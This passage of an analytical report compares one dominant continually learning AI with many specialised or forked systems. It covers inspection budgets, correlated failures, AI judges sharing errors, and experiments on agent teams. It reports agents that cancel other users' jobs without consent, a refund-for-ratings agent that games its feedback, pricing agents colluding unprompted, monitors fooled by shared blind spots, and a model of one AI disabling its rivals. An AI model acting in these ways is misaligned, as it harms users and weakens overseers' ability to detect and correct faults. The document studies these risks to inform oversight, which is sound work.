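| 40 specialized learners, quarterly | 160 | 30 | 4,800 |
| 2,000 customer forks, quarterly | 8,000 | 30 | 240,000 |

The dominant learner and the specialists each need about 22 or 23 full-time inspectors, despite the large difference in the number of reviews. The forks need more than a thousand, even though a single firm owns them all in this example, because the work depends on the number of distinct models rather than the number of owners.

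Part of the specialists' result comes from inspecting them less often. If inspected monthly, they would need 14,400 person-days, nearly three times as many as the dominant learner, because inspectors would repeat the general tests for each specialist. But the dominant learner might also need tests for how each domain affects the others, and 40 domains form 780 pairs. If each pair took one person-day to check, a full review of the dominant learner would take 1,200 person-days, the same as one round of reviews for all 40 specialists.

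Nobody would fully review 2,000 forks every quarter, so inspectors would have to choose among them. If 20 forks have become unsafe, a random sample of 200 has about an 88% chance of including at least one, but on average it includes only two. Automatic screening could find more. If a screen performed as well on forks as Das and colleagues' monitor did on reasoning, it would flag about 14 of the 20 unsafe forks and 193 of the 1,980 sound ones. Reviewing all 207 would take about as much work as reviewing the random sample and would find seven times as many unsafe forks. The screen would still miss six, and it might miss more if the screening model had the same blind spots as the forks.

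### Who can inspect, and how fast a fix spreads

The budget assumes that inspectors will have access to the systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that inspecting a continually learning system requires ongoing access to its training data, updates and current weights. With one dominant learner, a government would need to negotiate access with only one company and could build a permanent team to inspect that system. But the team would depend on the company for access, and few people outside the company would have worked with a comparable system. Forty specialized learners would require 40 agreements, but each field already has outside experts who can judge the work, such as lawyers who can tell when a legal argument is misleading.

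Researchers may be unable to read a model's full reasoning. Das and colleagues left Grok 4.3 out of their analysis of reasoning because its developer encrypts the full reasoning text. The logs of a private fork may also contain a customer's business secrets, so the customer might resist an inspection that the developer would accept.

Outsiders can find faults that a developer has missed. Betley and colleagues, who worked outside OpenAI, discovered emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's researchers then looked for causes and remedies. The discovery required only the ability to train a copy of the model, which a dominant learner's owner could also allow. Rivals can also buy and test a competitor's public product, though not a private fork, and the owner of one specialist may lack the expertise to judge another. It is unclear how often rivals would find faults that independent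 researchers miss.

The owner of a pooled dominant learner can correct a fault for every user in one update, but a bad update spreads just as fast. Releasing updates to 1% of users first would catch faults that appear within days, but could miss one like the customer service agent's, which took dozens of rounds to develop. Restoring last month's weights would discard everything the system had learned since then in every trade, so the owner would have a strong reason to delay. A specialist's owner would lose only what the system had learned in one trade.

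With 40 specialists, a bad update to one harms only its own field, but 40 companies must each repair any fault the specialists share. A firm with 2,000 forks controls them all but may have to adapt the repair to each set of weights. Wang and colleagues removed misalignment from one model with only 200 good examples, which suggests that such repairs could take little training. *An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason for caution, because its models also seemed to recover after a few examples. Differences in answer length explained most of that recovery, and after correcting for length, the researchers could make the models misaligned again.

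Infrequent inspection can cancel some of the benefit of containing faults. Suppose 40 million people use either one dominant learner or 40 specialists with a million users each, and every system is equally likely to become unsafe at a random time. Inspectors review the dominant learner monthly and the specialists quarterly. If only an inspection can reveal a fault, it lasts half the inspection interval on average, or about 15 days in the dominant learner and 45 in a specialist. A fault then causes 600 million person-days of exposure in the dominant learner and 45 million in a specialist. But any of the 40 specialists could fail, so their expected total is three times as high. If inspectors reviewed every system equally often, the expected totals would be the same, and the specialists would have the advantage that each fault exposes fewer people.

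### Drift limits, update logs and periodic inspection

Regulators could require a new review whenever a system has changed by more than a set amount, rather than on a fixed schedule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests such drift limits, along with logs of what a system has learned. A drift limit would make 2,000 forks much easier to oversee if most of them changed little, but it is hard to choose what to measure.

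The distance between the old and new weights is a poor guide to safety by itself. Earlier work that Bach and colleagues build on found that safety can stay nearly constant as the weights change and then collapse at a sharp boundary. A small change in one direction may therefore do more harm than a large change in another. A limit on weight changes would also miss systems that learn through notes. The success rate of Zhao and colleagues' GPT-4o agent on harmful browser requests rose by 13 percentage points although its weights did not change.

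A limit based on behavior would catch both kinds of change if it covered several kinds of misconduct separately. It would need frequent automatic tests, some kept secret so that developers could not train on them. Looking inside the model might give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the pattern linked to toxic characters sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary tests did. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, so relying on this method alone would be risky.

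Update logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. Shao and colleagues could trace their customer service agent's collapse to one refund because they had a record of each round. Someone reading the same logs beforehand might not have noticed a problem, since a refund followed by a good rating looks normal. When a model stores what it learns in its weights, a log can list the training examples but not show what the model learned from them. Logs also let an owner return to the last safe version, if the owner has kept a copy.

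Periodic inspection works best against gradual decline. Several checks would have shown a clear trend in the Qwen models that lost safety over 200 steps, but a sudden change can occur just after an inspection and go unnoticed until the next one. The early decline in Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggests inspecting a system often during its first weeks in a new field and less often afterwards, with extra reviews when automatic tests detect a change. This schedule would suit specialists that stay in one field. A dominant learner that keeps entering new fields would continue to need frequent inspections.

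## How likely separate systems are to fail together

Suppose 20 AI systems each have a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, and the chance that all 20 fail in the same year is practically zero. If everyone instead uses one equally reliable system, the chance of a serious failure is 2% a year, but that failure affects everyone.

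If half of each system's risk comes from a common cause that makes all 20 fail together, that cause occurs in about 1% of years. Each system also has a 1% chance of failing by itself, so the chance of at least one failure in a given year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99^20, or about 19%. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of a component's failures that comes from the common cause, here 0.5.

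| Arrangement | At least one system fails | More than half fail |
|---|---|---|
| One system for everyone | 2% | 2% |
| 20 systems, independent | 33% | Practically zero |
| 20 systems, beta of 0.2 | 28% | 0.4% |
| 20 systems, beta of 0.5 | 19% | 1% |

The average user faces a 2% risk in every row.

### One failure or many at once

The first column applies if any single failure would be catastrophic, as it might be with engineered diseases. Each of 20 independent systems would then need a failure probability about one-twentieth of the single system's to bring the total risk down to 2%. Many systems are safer if serious harm requires most of them to fail, as in the second column, but how much safer depends on beta. With a beta of 0.5, 20 systems only halve the risk.

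Even a small beta can make a backup much less reliable. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives the example of two disks, either of which can do the job alone. With a beta of 8%, meaning that 8% of disk failures are due to a common cause, the chance of losing both disks within a year is 0.16%. Ignoring the common cause would give 0.03%. The model is crude because its common cause always disables everything, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. A real flaw might disable 12 systems out of 20.

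Specialized learners also cannot replace one another the way the disks can. If the only good litigation system fails, a chip-design system cannot take over its cases. Sutskever's niches would therefore confine a failure to one field but leave that field without a backup. A handful of general-purpose rivals would provide backups, as long as customers could switch quickly and the rivals did not share the fault.

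### The polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the "polarity problem". To compare the safety of the two outcomes, they suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. A single superintelligence would then have a 10% chance of being aligned, while in a world with a great many, about 10% would be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates. They tentatively prefer the second world because there might be enough aligned AIs to protect people. Even if there weren't, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

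The argument relies on the law of large numbers, which requires independent outcomes. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%. If all 100 get their values from one base model, there is a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none are. If there is a 50% chance that the base model determines the outcome for all 100 and a 50% chance that their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 54%.

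Much also depends on how many aligned AIs people need. If they need at least 20 out of 100, and each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, they will get enough only 0.2% of the time, so relying on a single AI with a 10% chance would be safer. With a large number of AIs, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10%, which helps only if 10% is enough. If any one of the 90 misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe alone, the ten aligned ones would not help much. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge a related danger, that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AIs. They accept that a high enough chance of such conflict would reverse their preference for many AIs over one.

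The same draft models whether several AIs would survive. The first AI needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rivals. The next AI appears after a lag and needs time to prepare a defense. The first ends up alone if its attack takes less time than the lag and the defense together. With a lag of 15 days, a defense that takes 3 and an attack that takes 30, both survive. With a lag of 60 days and an attack that takes 6, the first AI wins easily. The model assumes that every AI seeks power and attacks when it can. A shared base model would make the defender's position worse, because the attacker could look for its rivals' weaknesses by examining itself.

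### When everyone uses the most accurate system

Shared errors can make decisions worse even without a disaster. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It proves that two firms can both be right to adopt the same, more accurate algorithm and yet make worse decisions overall than if neither had.

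A small example shows how this can happen. Three applicants are worth 10, 2 and 0 to any employer. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the best remaining applicant on its list. Each firm's own recruiters rank the applicants correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order 30%. A commercial algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order 20%, but it gives both firms the same list.

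The people the two firms hire are worth 10.26 in total on average if each firm uses its own recruiters, and 10.0 if both use the algorithm. The best applicant goes unhired only when every list in use is wrong, which happens 9% of the time with two separate lists and 20% with one shared list. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to return to its own recruiters.

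The loss in this example is under 3%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the loss. At 85% accuracy, the shared list in the example would beat the two separate ones.

Some critics of monoculture worry more about individuals whom every employer rejects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. But competent recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants, so only part of that gap reflects shared mistakes.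 *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on whether monoculture makes such exclusion more likely at all.

### How alike models' errors are

How much independence competing developers would provide depends on how often their models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

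More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern in 130 models with a stricter measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

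If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, by chance they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible, which gives 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

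Recent models fit the trend. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five small open-weight models were much less accurate on the same task, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20.

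Part of this pattern could come from the tests. If 4% of the answer key is wrong, three perfect models will all be marked wrong on the same questions. Such faults make up a larger share of recorded errors as models get stronger. Difficult questions also cause models to fail together. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models, and the correlation between frontier models hardly changed. Still, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any figure for excess agreement depends on the baseline, models and questions researchers choose.

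Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all systems fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations. This looks like the common cause in the beta-factor model, though the result rests on only 17 problems.

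Models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### How much separate developers help

Several studies compare pairs of models from the same developer or family with pairs from different ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) asked 15 open-weight models whether statements were true and read the answers from the models' internal activity. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions.

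| Average error correlation | Same developer or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In the beta-factor model, the correlation between two systems' failures is roughly equal to beta, so these numbers give a rough idea of the beta an industry might have. Every copy of a pooled dominant learner has the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so its beta is 1. The correlation between distinct models from a single developer is well below that. Using models from different developers reduces the correlation further, but by less, and in one case not at all. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having distinct models, which a single firm could also have if it kept several that were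 trained separately.

All these figures describe ordinary mistakes on tests. Nobody has measured a beta for rare and dangerous failures, such as two systems deceiving their owners in the same week. The tests also don't cover outages at a shared supplier, which can stop models that have nothing else in common.

Combining systems can still reduce failures when the systems are only partly independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They ran 48 programs, all of which had passed an entry test, on a million cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the cases, against about 115 expected under independence. Many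 of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, a cause that no choice of model would remove. Even so, letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of three or five LLM-generated programs achieved about 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would bring. Groups written entirely by one model achieved less than 30%.

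Similar systems can also do good together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put language models into a simulated stock market. In a separate test of seven models, the more capable ones responded more alike, and whether they shared a developer made no clear difference. The average of *N* traders' deviations from pure price correction has a variance of

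(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²,

where *σ*² is one trader's variance and *ρ* is the correlation between traders. More traders shrink the first term and leave the second untouched. In their data, even an unlimited number of models would have reduced the variance only by about half, from 0.021 to 0.010.

When the models had sound information, they kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. The researchers then gave every model the same misleading commentary, which claimed the stock was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared. When only language models traded, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level with random traders. The harm came from a shared source of information, and separate ownership of the models would not have changed that.

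### AI judges that share errors

Developers increasingly use one AI to check another, so shared errors also weaken oversight. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which needed no judge, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

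Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and their three frontier judges to about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

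A majority vote can be less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote those that were right.

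Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim. If each accepts false claims at a rate of *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.36, that is 4.2%. Choosing checkers from different families, with *ρ* at 0.26, lowers it to 3.3%. Keeping the original families but reducing *p* to 7% lowers it to 2.8%. In their experiments, the checkers' accuracy mattered so much that pairs from different families were not consistently safer, despite their lower correlation.

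The formula also applies to the automatic screening of customer forks. In the earlier example, one screen missed six of 20 unsafe forks. Two screens with that miss rate would both miss about two forks if their errors were independent, but about four if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The second screen would still be useful, but with correlated errors it would catch only about two of the six forks the first one missed, instead of about four.

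Inspectors can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. This test found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot find cases where both models consistently prefer the false statement, which are the most dangerous errors in a checker that otherwise seems reliable.

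A more varied panel can make judges' errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the three-judge frontier panel still gave slightly better verdicts by majority vote, because the small judges made so many mistakes.

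If one learner dominated, the most capable system available to check its work would often be another copy of it. Competing developers would offer alternatives, but if their models had converged as much as today's frontier models have, they would be less independent than one would expect of models from different developers.

### Whether different experience would make systems diverge

Patel expects AI minds to become more varied as they learn from different work. Nobody has yet compared the errors of systems that spent months in different jobs, so the evidence comes from models trained in the ordinary way.

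The most direct support comes from image recognition. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from the random starting point alone to entirely different datasets. The models' errors overlapped less as their training differed more, and least when their datasets differed. Models can also differ without being less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions about the same person.

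A common starting point limits how much models differ after training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image models trained further from the same pretrained weights made similar mistakes, while models trained from scratch made different ones. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found a little more variety among language models, where copies of one pretrained model could end up applying what they had learned to new cases in a few different ways.

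Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, show why some habits survive further training. They trained a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model compared it to a river, not a sandwich, in 48% of its answers, although no training example had mentioned a river. A single example was enough to strengthen a metaphor the model already tended to use, but the model began using the sandwich metaphor only after the researchers had repeated it five to seven times.

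A deployed system would meet common situations thousands of times, so it could easily unlearn its old habits in them. It might never meet a rare emergency, so its response to one would probably still come from the base model. If so, a litigation system and a chip-design system would differ most in their everyday work and least in unusual dangers, where a shared failure would do the most harm. This is an inference from a small experiment on metaphors. Research on emergent misalignment also found that narrow training sometimes changes behavior broadly, which could make specialists less alike, but in unplanned ways.

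Evidence on whether specialists built on one base model fail together is limited. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight language models on several subjects. A base model that did well on one kind of financial text tended to do well on another and on recognizing emotions, while its results on sorting news articles were less closely related. So the quality of a base model carries over to its specialists, more strongly when their jobs are similar. But the study compared average scores, which cannot show whether two specialists would fail at the same time.

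Simulations of diverging agents provide little more evidence. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), five identical agents developed different dispositions, such as calmness or pessimism, after different experiences. But the designers had built in a feedback loop that strengthened small differences, and they measured dispositions rather than errors. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) hypothesizes that copies with the same weights would specialize as their memories diverged. It also compares such copies to voltmeters from one factory. Averaging their readings removes random noise but leaves any calibration error they share.

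Systems with different experience can still learn the same behavior if their owners reward the same thing. The customer service agent that learned to give refunds to get good ratings could have learned this at any company that trained on ratings. Forty firms might each train their own system on their own data and still teach all of them to please customers at the expense of safety.

### Shared base models and distillation

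Two common practices save developers money but would make separate systems less likely to diverge. One is building on another company's base model, as Cognition did. The other is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. A company that distills a leading model can gain much of its ability without access to its weights, but may also copy its mistakes. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that weaknesses attackers can exploit in a large model may pass unnoticed to every model distilled from it.

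Distillation seems to be widespread. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested for it by comparing models' responses and by using manipulative prompts to see whether models would misstate their identity. Most of the models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. This evidence is indirect, since models can also resemble each other because they were trained on the same websites, and some of the prompts may have led models to play a role.

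*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that distilling from several models preserves less variety than developers may assume, because models from different companies often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions.

Distillation could matter most just after one firm achieves continual learning. Rivals would want to catch up quickly, and training on the leader's outputs would be faster than gathering years of experience themselves. That would keep several firms in the market and limit the leader's power, but their systems might all inherit flaws the leader had not yet found. Slower rivals that trained on their own data would protect better against a common failure, if they stayed in business.

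Regulators could require developers to disclose which base model they started from and which models' outputs they trained on. Disclosure would not reveal every shared flaw, because models with no declared connection can still make the same mistakes. A customer that wants one system to check another would also need to test the pair on the same cases and count how often both are wrong.

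## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Separate systems can harm people through the way they interact, even if each would pass its own safety test. An agent in a team may notice a fault and leave it alone because the faulty part is another agent's job. Agents that share a computing budget may each start their own user's work and use up the budget before anything is finished. Pricing agents for rival shops may keep prices high without communicating. A small mistake can also spread through agents that handle their inputs correctly. For example, one agent may record a drug dose in the wrong unit, a second may order stock to match, and a third may send it to the wards. *Agents of Chaos* warns that when agents have tools, memory and authority to act, small mistakes like this can grow into irreversible actions.

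### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with a single shared one in 77 scenarios in which users compete for something scarce. In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. In the software scenarios, four people each want a repair included in a release, but the testing machines cannot check every repair before the deadline. In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients call when the calendar is full, so each booking displaces someone's routine appointment. In the remaining scenarios, up to 16 people share a food order or a travel or restaurant booking, and one of them makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

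In one arrangement, each user has an agent that can message the other agents. In the other, a single coordinator serves everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order.

| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Software release | Value of repairs included, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
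| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honored the specific request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good total score can hide unfair treatment of some users.

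At the clinic, the gap between the separate agents and the coordinator depended on how the information arrived. When each patient explained everything in one call, separate agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts came in over several calls, the agents' rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's was 92.6%. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed in the several-call condition, nobody had made the booking even though at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. Opus 5 teams did better when they could communicate only through shared notes and the calendar than when they could also send direct messages.

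Simple changes removed much of the gap. Three added instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the clinic teams' success rates to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above their coordinators' rates. In the shared orders, agents often paid before reading the message that contained the request. Software that blocked payment until an agent had read its messages turned 73% of failed Opus 5 runs into successes, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. In the hardest software scenario, adding a leader with no guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. Telling every agent the release manager's priorities, without adding a leader, raised it to 97%.

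This is the closest controlled test of many systems against one, but the coordinator only roughly resembles a dominant learner. The separate agents in each team were copies of the same model, so the experiment varied how many users each agent served, not how many firms owned the agents. A dominant firm would probably still run a separate copy for each customer, and those copies could neglect a shared budget just as these did. The clinic coordinator handled at most a few dozen callers, far fewer than a system serving a whole economy would. It also had to decide whose needs came first, and customers might not want to give one company that power.

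### When safety is nobody's job

Users in those scenarios wanted different things, whereas *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose members share a goal. In one task, agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it cannot do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so it must treat at least 27, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

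Either a single agent did this job, or a manager divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. The share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With Sonnet 4.6 the gap was only about one point. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. A model's result on one task therefore poorly predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another.

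Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They checked whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than a team's. When they accounted for those three behaviors, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so the behaviors explain about 84% of the original difference. On the recommender, the behaviors explain only 16% of the difference, which was not statistically significant.

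The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers assigned agents to teams at random, but they only observed who tested and who fixed, so something else could have affected both those behaviors and the results. Another AI model labeled the behaviors from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for every label.

The remedies provide a more direct test, because the researchers did assign them at random. The figures below are average gains in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

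| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the team with one agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Write a shared safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Name one programmer as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Use both a document and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead could edit any part of the program. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

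Specialized learners from different firms would be especially prone to this problem if they worked on one project, as in a patchwork of agents. Each firm would have a contract for its own part, and a lead would need permission from all of them to rewrite everyone's work. A customer hiring several firms could require this permission in their contracts. A dominant firm could appoint the lead itself, but its system would then be judging its own work, and the lead's errors would be correlated with those of the agents it checked.

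### Pricing agents that stop competing

Teams need cooperation to succeed, but sellers who cooperate can harm their customers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues describe their study as the first to test whether language models would collude without being instructed to. Their GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

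*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a similar market with four sellers, each of which pays 1 to make a unit. If the sellers compete, the price settles at about 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If they act together as a monopolist would, they charge 2.05 and each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so each has a reason to undercut the others. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions only told them to maximize long-run profit.

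Lee measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured. Lee used the cheapest models from each provider and ran each kind of market 20 times.

| Sellers | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
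| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers did not compete either. Their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove away customers and profit.

The setup around a model also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. When agents saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing less often, they moved toward competitive prices. An inspector who examined only the model could therefore miss the problem.

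### Whether copies coordinate more readily

Copies of one model coordinate more easily because they tend to make the same choices. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that models from one family converge on the same choice more often when they cannot communicate. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) also found in *More than Independent* that copies of one model coordinate more readily than mixed groups.

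In markets, however, mixing models has not reliably prevented collusion. Lee's mixed markets captured 31% of the gap on average and the single-model markets captured 40%, but chance could explain the difference. Only the market with four different models was clearly less collusive than the single-model average, and that result depended on which statistical test Lee used. Gemini's high opening price led other models to charge more. After about 30 rounds, neither Gemini nor Claude often responded to a rival's price cut.

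*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of firms that could divide several products between them instead of competing in each. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, pairs running the same model averaged about 3.0 and pairs running models from different providers averaged about 3.2, so using different providers did not protect customers in this experiment.

Other differences between sellers may matter more than who made the model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), two identical agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. Replacing one with an agent that pursued only immediate profit reduced this markup to 10%, and giving one agent less data on its rival's prices reduced it to 7%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one reduced it only to 21%. With three identical sellers the markup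 rose to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

These results suggest that rival learners with different data and goals might find collusion harder. They are less reassuring about Sutskever's niches, where a sole supplier can charge a monopoly price without coordinating with anyone.

Copies can also coordinate worse when the task requires them to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests to complete eight jobs. Gemini groups completed 5.5 jobs on average when every agent saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a way to split up. Experience in different jobs might also help weight forks split up, although nobody has tested this.

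### What learning and ownership would change

The language models' weights did not change during any of these experiments, and most runs were short. Lee's pricing agents wrote brief notes to themselves and saw the previous 20 rounds, but they did not carry experience from one market to another. Rival firms' learners would face the same competitors for years, and their owners would decide what counted as success.

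Feedback would probably fix some of these failures and strengthen others. A patient who misses an urgent appointment complains, and just a few instructions improved the clinic teams, so a system that learned from complaints might correct itself. High prices please the seller, so a system that learned from profit would get no signal to correct itself. It is less clear whether feedback would fix a fault in a jointly built product, because the harm may appear months later and the owners may disagree about whose system should learn from it.

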